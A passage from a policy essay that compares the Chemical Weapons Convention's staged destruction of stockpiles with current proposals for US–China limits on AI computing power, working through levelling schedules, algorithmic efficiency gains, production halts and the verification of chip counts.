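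On 24 April the Senate removed the condition. Jamestown Foundation's *Senate Action on Chemical Treaty Puts Pressure on Russian Duma* reports that senators rejected all five conditions that supporters called "killers". The Senate then approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26. The resolution kept a milder clause about Russia under which, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*, the United States would not accept any Russian attempt to make ratification depend on guarantees of American money.

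The supporters were right about ratification, since Russia followed within about six months, but its signature did not quickly lead to the destruction of its weapons, as the sceptics had warned. Even so, condition 29 would have been a poor remedy. Under the 1990 agreement Russia should have destroyed half its stockpile by the end of 1999, but it started in December 2002 and had destroyed 49 per cent by the end of 2010. A president who took the condition literally could not have ratified for well over a decade, and American stockpiles would have had no international inspectors in the meantime.

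Neither camp proposed that the United States should keep its weapons until Russia destroyed some. Kyl said the American stockpile would go "with or without" the Convention, and the senator on the other side said the country was destroying it whatever others did. They disagreed about joining the Convention but agreed on the question levelling out was meant to answer, which was whether one side could safely disarm ahead of the other.

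The treaty's opponents outside Congress did argue for keeping some chemical weapons. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation wanted the Convention redrafted so that the United States could remain a chemical weapons state, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets it remain a nuclear one. Without chemical weapons, he argued, the country would have to rely more on nuclear weapons to deter a chemical attack. But he worried mainly about states that stayed outside the treaty or cheated, and no order of destruction could have helped with that.

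### Did anyone feel less secure?

There is no sign that any possessor slowed its programme because another was late. The United States destroyed weapons for twelve years before Gorny opened. India and South Korea finished while the two largest holders still had tens of thousands of tonnes left. Russia finished while the United States still had most of the last tenth of its stockpile to destroy, and President Vladimir Putin complained that day that the Americans had repeatedly put off their deadline. No party has withdrawn from the Convention over the delays.

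South Korea destroyed its 602-tonne chemical weapons stockpile ahead of its extended deadline, despite the threat from North Korea, which has never joined the Convention. Thränert and Tucker report that North Korea was believed to have about 5,000 tons of blister and nerve agents, with weapons deployed close enough to the border to threaten Seoul.

Iran came closest to claiming that the delays had harmed security. In July 2011 its ambassador told the Council that the continued existence of chemical weapons threatened international peace and security (Gharib Abadi, 2011, *Statement by H.E. Mr Kazem Gharib Abadi*). He wanted the OPCW to formally recognise a missed deadline as non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. He also pointed out that half as much was destroyed worldwide in 2010 as in 2009. At the Conference in November, Iran accused the United States of planning to keep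 a stockpile. The American representative called the accusation absurd and said that weapons under full OPCW verification threatened nobody (Mikulak, 2011, *U.S. Exercises the Right of Reply to Iran*).

Iran had more reason than most states to take the subject seriously, because Iraq had attacked its soldiers and towns with chemical weapons in the 1980s. But it objected to the existence of the weapons and the unequal treatment of the states that had them. It did not argue that the balance between stockpiles had shifted against it, and it had no declared stockpile to hold back. Iran's dispute with the United States over nuclear inspections, which Mikulak raised in his reply, makes it hard to tell how much of the complaint was about chemical weapons. Iran was still objecting ten years later, in OPCW's *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), when the United States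 was the only declared possessor left.

Other governments worried more about the Convention's credibility. In a statement circulated by the OPCW (2013), the non-aligned states and China expressed "serious concern" that the deadline had passed. Thränert and Tucker feared that countries without chemical weapons would ask why they should bear the cost of declarations and inspections if the two largest possessors could not meet their own obligations. Even so, they advised governments to treat a delay fairly calmly. According to CBW Events, most governments blamed the overruns on technical and economic problems rather than on reluctance to disarm.

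### Why so few were alarmed

The schedule itself can hardly have reassured people, since Russia, the largest holder, missed the first milestone by three years. The milestones did make the delay visible. By 2000, seven years before the final deadline, it was clear that Russia would need help, and much of the foreign money came after that. A treaty with only a final date would have given other governments less warning. But the rule did nothing to keep the stockpiles in proportion once Russia fell behind.

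Inspection is a better explanation, because a government that wondered whether Russia was late or cheating could learn how much was in the depots and what the plants had processed. By mid-2007 the OPCW had carried out 354 inspections at storage sites and 875 at destruction plants. These inspections probably explain why so many states without chemical weapons accepted the decision of 2011. They do not explain American behaviour before 1997, when the US Army was destroying its weapons even though there were no international inspectors in Russia and officials in Washington had serious doubts about the Russian figures.

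The weapons had lost most of their military value for the United States by 1991, when Bush gave up the right to retaliate with them. Their value to Russia was less clear. The senator who argued against condition 29 acknowledged that some Russian officers saw nuclear and chemical weapons as the only way to make up for the near collapse of their conventional forces. Those officers lost the argument in Russia, and the delay seems to have been due more to lack of money than to any wish to keep the arsenal.

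Four of the five possessors also had other protection. Russia, the United States and India had nuclear weapons, and South Korea had an American alliance. Albania had 16 tonnes of chemical weapons to dispose of, which nobody had planned to use in a war. The effect of this other protection cannot be separated from that of the weapons' loss of military value, because a state with a stronger deterrent has less use for a chemical one. None of the five depended on its chemical stockpile for survival, so it mattered little to them whether the stockpiles were reduced at the same pace.

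Governments that did value chemical weapons mostly stayed out of the convention. In 2007 Thränert and Tucker listed Egypt, Israel, Syria and North Korea as the non-members believed to have them. Israel's military planners thought that nuclear weapons alone would not credibly deter a Syrian chemical attack, so they wanted a chemical deterrent as well. Syria appeared to regard its chemical arsenal as a counterweight to Israel's nuclear one. The levelling-out principle was designed for rivals like these, each afraid to disarm first, but neither ever destroyed a weapon under the ordinary schedule.

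## How current proposals for restraining AI order their steps

Several research groups fear that people will lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and want the United States and China to agree to restrain AI. The two countries are the kind of rivals that levelling out was designed for, and they start from very unequal positions, as countries with chemical weapons did in the 1980s. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites public estimates that American firms would make at least twenty times as many AI chips as Chinese producers in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least fifty times as many in 2026.

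Most of the proposals limit compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. They measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, and a group of chips by the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. They give far more detail on finding and monitoring chips than on reducing their number, and none appears to contain a timetable of cuts like the Convention's.

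### A ban on large training runs

The fullest treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

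To make the ban enforceable, each party would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a declared and monitored facility. The owners could keep using the chips to run existing models.

In the terms of the Geneva debate, this is an equal ceiling on states' activities, not their holdings, so a country with fifty times as many chips as its rival keeps them all. The draft lets an executive council, initially just the United States and China, cap the annual production of AI chips, but it sets no figure and includes no method for dividing the total between countries.

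The ceiling also has to fall over time to remain equally strict. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 1.1 × 10²³ operations could achieve what once took 10²⁴. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and lets the head of its technical body lower the ceiling immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China must both agree to keep the lower ceiling.

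The draft has no procedure for extending a deadline and no clause that lets one party wait for another. The owner of a data centre must switch off its chips if inspectors cannot establish what the centre is doing, and a factory must stop making AI chips if nobody can track them. A party that delays monitoring therefore loses the use of its own hardware. Under Article IV(10) of the 1990 US–Soviet agreement, by contrast, a late party would have kept its weapons and released its rival from faster cuts.

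This is a better incentive, but it is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Each can veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to switch off its own chips. The council can demand more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions, but only by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. As a last resort, any party could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, and the council would review them afterwards. Few governments, however, would threaten a military strike on a nuclear power for submitting an inventory three months late.

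### Six stages without deadlines

An appendix to the draft describes how governments might get from the present to the full treaty. Scher and colleagues call it "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China issue a joint declaration, renounce first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and make limited declarations of hardware |
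| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange confidential data every year and announce large training runs in advance |
| 3 | They lead negotiations on limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used |
| 4 | The treaty takes effect |
| 5 | Governments direct research towards making superintelligence safe |
| 6 | They put the results into practice |

The two largest holders move first, as in 1990, and other countries join as the stages proceed. This order serves two of the aims in paragraph 15 of the Convention's annex, early confidence-building and gradual experience. But the stages have no dates, and nothing specifies how well the tests in stage three must go before the limits apply. If one country stalled in the first three stages, the other could only stop too or continue alone.

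In their commentary on the treaty text, Scher and colleagues suggest another sequence, the closest thing in the draft to an order of destruction. Instead of declaring everything within 120 days, parties could declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. The sequence applies to sites, but a country whose chips were mostly in very large data centres would have to reveal most of its capacity first. Scher and colleagues argue that intelligence services need time to find small sites, but acknowledge that the sequence would also give states more time to hide chips.

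### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends pausing much later. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. During the pause, they would declare their compute, let inspectors count chips, and train models only in audited data centres. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did so.

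Plan A has a clearer order than the MIRI stages. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the plan's first mechanism as making compute visible and its second as a pause or slowdown. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), audited sites would account for 98.5 per cent of chips. The necessary technology would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes about ten years before anyone could build up compute that inspectors cannot track.

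The pause is triggered by the capability of the models, regardless of how many chips each side has. This is again a common ceiling, and it restricts the leader more because the follower can advance further before reaching it. Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Their finding is less reassuring during a pause than while the open projects are advancing, because a covert project would continue making more capable models after the open ones had stopped.

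### Why a pause becomes harder to hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models this problem. In its main example, two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. Both gain from the pause, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Monitoring can deter this only if it costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs.

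At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because it had been learning much of what it knew from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. But compute keeps doubling every six months while training is paused, so after two years the follower could catch up in 5.74 months.

In the example, cooperation stops being worthwhile once this time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. If both sides also commit to verified safety research, the basic agreement lasts until month 25.5. Plan A's pause would have to last 60 months. Gan's figures are illustrative, and some come from the AI Futures Project's own worked example, but whatever the exact numbers, a pause in training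 that allows chips to pile up makes it quicker to break out.

Few proposals for restraining AI deal with the order of steps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found caps on chip production in only two, the MIRI draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

Gan's model also implies that levelling by letting the weaker side build to parity would make a pause harder to police. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Cutting the leader's chips would not speed up the follower in this way, though it would presumably slow the leader's response to cheating.

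### Counting chips before limiting them

All these plans depend on knowing how many chips each country has. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into controlling the sites already under inspection, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. As the size of a dangerous cluster shrinks, they expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three to fail. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a full search would find more. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that hold the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, more than 600 times the MIRI draft's threshold of 16.

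This repeats the Convention's problem of the declared total, and several papers conclude that counting should start before any agreement on limits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) urges governments to begin tracking hardware soon because tracking will become harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the MIRI draft and examines how governments can keep the ability to impose limits if they later decide they need them. It adds that if catastrophically dangerous models already existed, even small clusters capable of running them would need monitoring.

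Other papers do not address the order of steps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers verification and self-reporting but not enforcement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, focuses on the aims of an agreement and how states might withdraw from it.

A simpler idea, so far discussed only informally online, is for each country to destroy a fraction of its chips once AI reaches some agreed level. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can determine what a working one is computing. But destruction also ends the chip's civilian uses, and it misses any chips left out of the initial count. If a country leaves 5 per cent of its chips uncounted and destroys 90 per cent of the rest, it keeps 14.5 per cent instead of 10. The idea has no timetable or rule on whether both countries should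 destroy the same fraction.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who moves first | Check before the next step | If a party stalls or cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, treaty text | Operations per training run | All parties together | No successive steps | Chips switched off, then sanctions or force |
| Scher and colleagues, six stages | No compute limit until stage 4 | United States and China | Trials of verification, with no pass mark | No rule before stage 4 |
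| Plan A | Capability of the best models | United States and China | Audited tracking of nearly all chips | Covert projects expected to fall behind open ones |
| Destroying a share of chips | Number of chips | Not specified | A count of each side's chips | No rule |

### What AI drafters have taken from the Convention

Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention repeatedly, mostly for its institutions. They use it as a precedent for challenge inspections, for declaring and inspecting production facilities, and for banning transfers. They also refer to its controls on listed chemicals and to the American law that applied it to private industry. They take their procedure for resolving disputes from the Convention but cut the time allowed for answering a question from ten days to five. They also adopt its right to withdraw when a country's supreme interests are in danger, but they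 require 12 months' notice instead of 90 days, and the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. In the MIRI draft, it goes ahead only if every council member agrees, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one in America. The draft may allow this because both countries would also gather their own intelligence. If the council approves an inspection, the inspectors must get access within 24 hours, much sooner than under the Convention.

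*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft moratorium that incorporates principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the Convention as evidence that even the most effective agreements have exceptions and violators.

No AI proposal appears to have used the order of destruction or the principle of levelling out. The MIRI draft mentions destruction under the Convention only to note that most declared production facilities are gone. One reason may be that people drafting AI agreements mainly want to prevent something that does not yet exist, while the Convention's negotiators had to dispose of existing stockpiles. Another may be that research on verification has concentrated on nuclear treaties, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes.

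### What governments have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but not to limit training, chips or anything else the proposals would count. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived official talks on AI governance at their May summit. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) notes that the two leaders did not discuss American chip export controls.

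In September, the US and Chinese governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not imply talks on banning superintelligence. In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

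These steps resemble parts of stages one and two in the MIRI appendix, but they don't include declarations of hardware or advance notice of training runs. The existing restrictions on the chip trade between the two countries are unilateral, so each government can tighten or relax its own rules without asking the other. The United States controls exports of advanced chips to China, and China has been restricting imports of American chips, according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026).

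### The case against international limits

According to *US & China Just Agreed On Something*, in the newsletter Prompt Guy (2026), Trump has argued that slowing down would let China catch up. Anthropic took a related position in May 2026, when it set out how the United States could stay ahead, mainly by defending its chip advantage through export controls. On this view, the inequality that a levelling rule would remove provides security. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog made the same point against Plan A, calling it a bet in which the United States gives up part of its lead while China cheats and eventually leaves.

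Semafor reports that other critics, accelerationists who want AI to develop as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right, a pause would give up large benefits without any gain.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour cooperation but not an arms control deal. They want technical experts to exchange good practice on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and they would keep export controls off the agenda. This is easier to achieve than an arms control deal and close to what the two governments have done, but it would not change the balance of compute.

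In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman raises the objection that bears most directly on the order of steps. He argues that verification can show whether a state is complying but cannot give it a reason to continue as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also points out that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the necessary verification systems do not yet exist. Friedman is asking for what the Convention's drafters called undiminished security, which better inspection alone cannot provide. China, with far fewer chips, would want to know whether a limit would freeze its disadvantage, while the United States would want to know how much of its lead it would lose, and how soon.

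## A levelling schedule for AI computing power, worked through

Drafting a schedule is the easiest way to see how much of its lead a country would lose, and how soon. Suppose three countries have 60, 20 and 5 units of compute, where one unit is 100,000 H100-equivalents. These holdings are invented, but the gaps between them are modest compared with the gap the Carnegie Endowment estimates between American and Chinese chip output.

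Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second at a standard numerical precision, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The definition leaves out a chip's memory and how fast chips can exchange data, though both matter in training. The MIRI draft partly corrects for this by requiring monitoring of any cluster whose speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s.

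### Two ways down from 60 units

Both schedules in the table take the leader from 60 units to 5 in five equal annual steps, so the equal ceiling falls by 11 units a year.

| End of year | Equal proportions | Equal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 20 / 5 | 60 / 20 / 5 |
| 1 | 49 / 16.3 / 4.1 | 49 / 20 / 5 |
| 2 | 38 / 12.7 / 3.2 | 38 / 20 / 5 |
| 3 | 27 / 9 / 2.3 | 27 / 20 / 5 |
| 4 | 16 / 5.3 / 1.3 | 16 / 16 / 5 |
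| 5 | 5 / 1.7 / 0.4 | 5 / 5 / 5 |

The leader gives up 55 units under either schedule, so the two differ only in what the other countries keep. If every country cuts by the same proportion, the leader always has three times as much as the second country and twelve times as much as the third. The treaty would fix the followers' present rank, and the third country would finish with about 42,000 H100-equivalents, a twelfth of what it started with. The followers would object for much the same reason as France did in the 1980s.

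Under the ceiling, the leader destroys 33 units in the first three years while the other two countries destroy none. It starts with more than twice as much as those two combined and finishes with half as much. Its negotiators would object to that reversal even if they accepted the size of their own cuts.

The 1990 agreement required equal proportional cuts first and a common ceiling later, but the two stockpiles were much closer in size than the compute holdings here. A similar compromise on compute would only delay the leader's objection.

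Even 5 units is a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, their draft's limit for a training run. At the same rate, 500,000 H100s would need about 34 minutes, if they could all work together efficiently. A ceiling this high would therefore have to come with limits on how countries use the chips they keep.

### When the lead is the asset

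Every schedule debated in Geneva was supposed to end at zero, so levelling out concerned only the transition. An AI schedule that leaves chips for civilian use would end above zero, and the final ratio between countries would remain in place for as long as the agreement lasted. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on how much computing power each country may keep permanently, a question that did not arise under the Convention.

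"Undiminished security" is also harder to define for compute. A chemical arsenal above a certain size was useful even if a rival had a larger one, so a large holder could lose most of its stockpile and still have a deterrent. Much of the value of compute lies in training better models than a rival, or training them sooner. If a government defines its security as this lead, any gain for the followers is an equal loss for the leader, and no schedule can leave both sides' security undiminished.

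A government could instead ask for enough compute to defend its networks and run its economy. This would resemble Morel's smallest useful arsenal, and the government would accept a ceiling of 5 units if that were enough. But how much a country needs for defence depends on the models its rivals can train, so the leader would want to know what the others could do with their 5 units before agreeing to keep only 5.

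Scher and colleagues count the danger from AI itself as part of security. They admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" but consider this worthwhile because they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous. If they are right, the leading country becomes safer by giving up its lead. But the argument can persuade only a government that shares their fear. A leading country that expects to control its own models has little reason to accept the ceiling.

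Equal proportions look more negotiable. The leader keeps its rank, but the gap between first and second shrinks from 40 units to 3.3. The followers might accept this if they expected to fall further behind without an agreement.

### A unit that gains value

A given amount of compute becomes more useful every year as developers find better methods and data, whereas a tonne of sarin was no more lethal in 2007 than in 1997, and probably less so if it had decayed. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

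Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, and a country cuts its compute by a share c. Then:

effective capacity after one year = starting capacity × (1 − c) × g

The country's effective capacity falls only if (1 − c) × g is less than 1, so c must exceed 1 − 1/g. If g is 3, the country has to cut its compute by more than two thirds every year. The Convention's third milestone required a cut of 45 per cent in seven years. A country that met that milestone exactly, with g at 3, would have 0.55 × 3⁷, or about 1,200 times its original effective capacity.

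The figure of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That corresponds to a g of 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study.

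Newer estimates tend to be higher and less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares some models with earlier ones that they matched using less compute. The compute needed fell by a median factor of about 10 a year, but individual cases ranged from 2 to 400, and the researchers called the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by averaging the trends at several levels of capability, using subjectively chosen weights.

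The best current estimate of g is probably Anson Ho's, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026. After reviewing the literature, some of it his own, Ho guessed that g is about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He added that his answer might change from day to day. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, had no newer overall estimate in November.

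These figures are easy to confuse with falls in price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and price competition between AI companies also lower that cost, but they don't reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these effects by looking only at open models, where competition matters less, and removing the fall in hardware prices. It found that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year, but this figure concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. If a drafter put 13 into the formula, the schedule would require cuts of 92 per cent a year, partly because chips had become cheaper.

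The table applies the range of estimates to the leader, which starts with the equivalent of 6 million H100s.

| g | Annual cut needed to keep effective capacity constant | Leader's effective capacity after its cut from 60 units to 5 | H100-equivalents it could keep after five years with no gain in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.7 times the original | 187,500 |
| 3 | 67% | 20 times | 24,700 |
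| 10 | 90% | 8,300 times | 60 |
| 50 | 98% | 26 million times | Less than one |

Nobody knows whether the higher rates could last five years, so the bottom row mainly shows how little a drafter can plan that far ahead. Even at the lowest rate, the leader's effective capacity rises under a schedule that takes away eleven twelfths of its chips. The ceiling does not require the third country to cut anything. If g is 3, that country's 5 units can do as much after two years and three months as the leader's 60 could at the start. If g is 10, they reach that level in 13 months.

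The ceiling would therefore have to keep falling after it had levelled the holdings. To hold the leader's effective capacity constant, the limit would have to drop below 10,000 H100-equivalents in less than six years if g is 3, and in less than three years if g is 10. A country's entire permitted stock would then fit into a building that satellites cannot reliably identify as a data centre.

By the same arithmetic, if all three countries use equally good methods, a country with three times as much compute as another is roughly one year ahead when g is 3, but less than six months ahead when g is 10. Faster progress therefore reduces both what the leader gives up by levelling and what the cuts achieve.

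### Would cuts slow the research too?

These calculations assume that g stays the same when countries cut their compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers thus gain more from the same invention when they train on a larger scale, and some of the measured progress may come from the rapid growth of training runs.

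The researchers suggest that, at a scale of 10¹⁶ operations, methods may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for language models in general. Spread evenly over the decade, a 20-fold improvement means a g of 1.35, and a country would need to cut its compute by 26 per cent a year. A 22,000-fold improvement means a g of 2.7 and a yearly cut of 63 per cent.

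Cuts would therefore have a double effect if they forced developers back to very small training runs. But the MIRI draft's limit is a hundred million times higher than 10¹⁶ operations, and a ceiling of 5 units would allow far larger runs than the draft does. The researchers also extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to models trained with 10²³, and did not test the effect of better training data.

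Ho thinks better data explain much of the recent progress. One technique, distillation, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation helps followers catch up, but it cannot take them beyond the best existing model, so a halt to large training runs would eventually limit what they could gain from it.

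The evidence on research is less encouraging for a compute limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models and estimates how much compute developing each one took. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on a single machine with eight older chips.

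Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed the failures that came before them. The hardware needed for the typical innovation has also been roughly doubling every year, and on that trend it would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is still a five-hundredth of what each country would keep under the ceiling.

A schedule for compute would therefore need a limit on research alongside it, as the MIRI draft has. *The Closing Window*, which Barnett also wrote, suggests keeping track of the leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. This could work while few people can advance the field, but it would work much less well if AI did the research. There are early signs of AI taking on that work. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from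 2 per cent a year earlier.

### Production has to stop first

The Convention banned the production of chemical weapons from the first day, so every tonne destroyed reduced the stockpile. The AI industry, by contrast, is still expanding. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If the leader in the example destroys 11 units in the first year while its companies install 15 new ones, it ends the year with 64 units, four more than it started with. Under a rule that counted only destruction, as the Convention's percentages do, this would count as success.

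Governments could stop AI chip production more easily than most other parts of the AI industry. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a halt is feasible because there are few factories to watch, and that secret factories could not make frontier chips for some years yet.

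A halt would also reduce existing stocks without destruction, because companies usually replace AI chips after a few years. If chips last five years and a country's stock is evenly spread by age, a fifth of its chips go out of use each year. The leader would lose 12 units in the first year, slightly more than the schedule requires. The real decline would be slower at first, because most chips in a fast-growing stock are new and owners would run old chips longer if they could not replace them.

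For the followers, however, a production halt works like a proportional cut. A country building its own chip industry to escape export controls would have to stop before it caught up. It would probably demand a lower ceiling for the leader in return, so the production ban and the levelling rule would have to be part of the same bargain.

### Copies and methods survive

Shredding a chip would meet the Convention's standard of essentially irreversible destruction, but a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *The Closing Window* adds that developers routinely save many copies during training, and that an insider could extract one even from secure hardware.

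The paper also sorts possible setbacks to AI restraint by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments might persuade a country that has refused inspections to accept them. Regaining control of chips that have spread too widely would be difficult, and undoing an advance in methods or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible.

The Convention did not erase the recipe for sarin either. It relied on the time a state would need to rebuild its plants and on the chance that others would notice. Destroying chips would create the same delay and risk of detection for a state that wanted to train new models. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them.

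This answer does not cover models that already exist. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models for a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A schedule can therefore keep a dangerous model from spreading only if it takes effect before someone trains that model. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously seem enough to substantially advance superintelligence research. That judgement is less secure now that AI seems to be speeding up AI research.

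### Civilian uses and private owners

A country that destroys a chip loses the work it did for hospitals, banks and laboratories, whereas a nerve agent shell has no civilian use. The Convention dealt with a milder form of this problem by judging ordinary chemicals by their purpose and letting some weapons plants convert to civilian production.

Conversion is also the best answer for chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses chips that are efficient at running models but poor at training them. A determined owner could probably adapt the existing specialised chips for training, so they are not a safe solution. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting ordinary chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does, at least with 2025 methods.

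Each of these measures preserves some civilian value but makes the cut easier to undo. An owner could replace slow cables much faster than a country could rebuild a chip factory. Converted chips could also still run models for longer on each problem, which improves results without new training. Scher and colleagues consider destroying all AI chips but doubt that the extra time a country would then need to break out is worth the loss.

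Companies own most AI chips and want more of them, whereas the chemical stockpiles belonged to armies. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Such companies would have the money to lobby against a schedule and a reason to do so.

Governments can regulate private property, and the Convention already requires states to declare the owners and operating companies of production plants, as *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities And Its Verification* sets out. But the US constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. At the 2025 price of about 500,000 dollars for 16 H100s, the leader's 55 units would cost 172 billion dollars. That is about five times the 2007 estimate for the entire American chemical destruction programme, and it leaves out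 buildings and lost business. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips in monitored facilities, possibly with subsidised electricity as an inducement. This is cheaper because no chips are destroyed.

Private ownership also makes it unclear whose chips count towards which ceiling. The leader's companies could move 15 units to data centres in a fourth country and keep using them over the internet. If the treaty counted chips by location, the leader would have met more than a quarter of its obligation without losing any compute. Counting by owner would also fail, because companies could rent chips instead of buying them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a register of owners and locations among its basic tools, but the register would also have to record the main users.

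### Hidden chips

A low ceiling requires a very accurate count of chips. Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million AI chips to a named company, though it attributed 1.1 million of them to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each was as fast as an H100, they would amount to 10 units, which is a sixth of the leader's original holdings but twice the ceiling.

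Small sites are hard to recognise. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a large cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A country could therefore spread a whole unit over a thousand containers. Training one model across so many sites would be slow and difficult, though researchers are working on methods for it.

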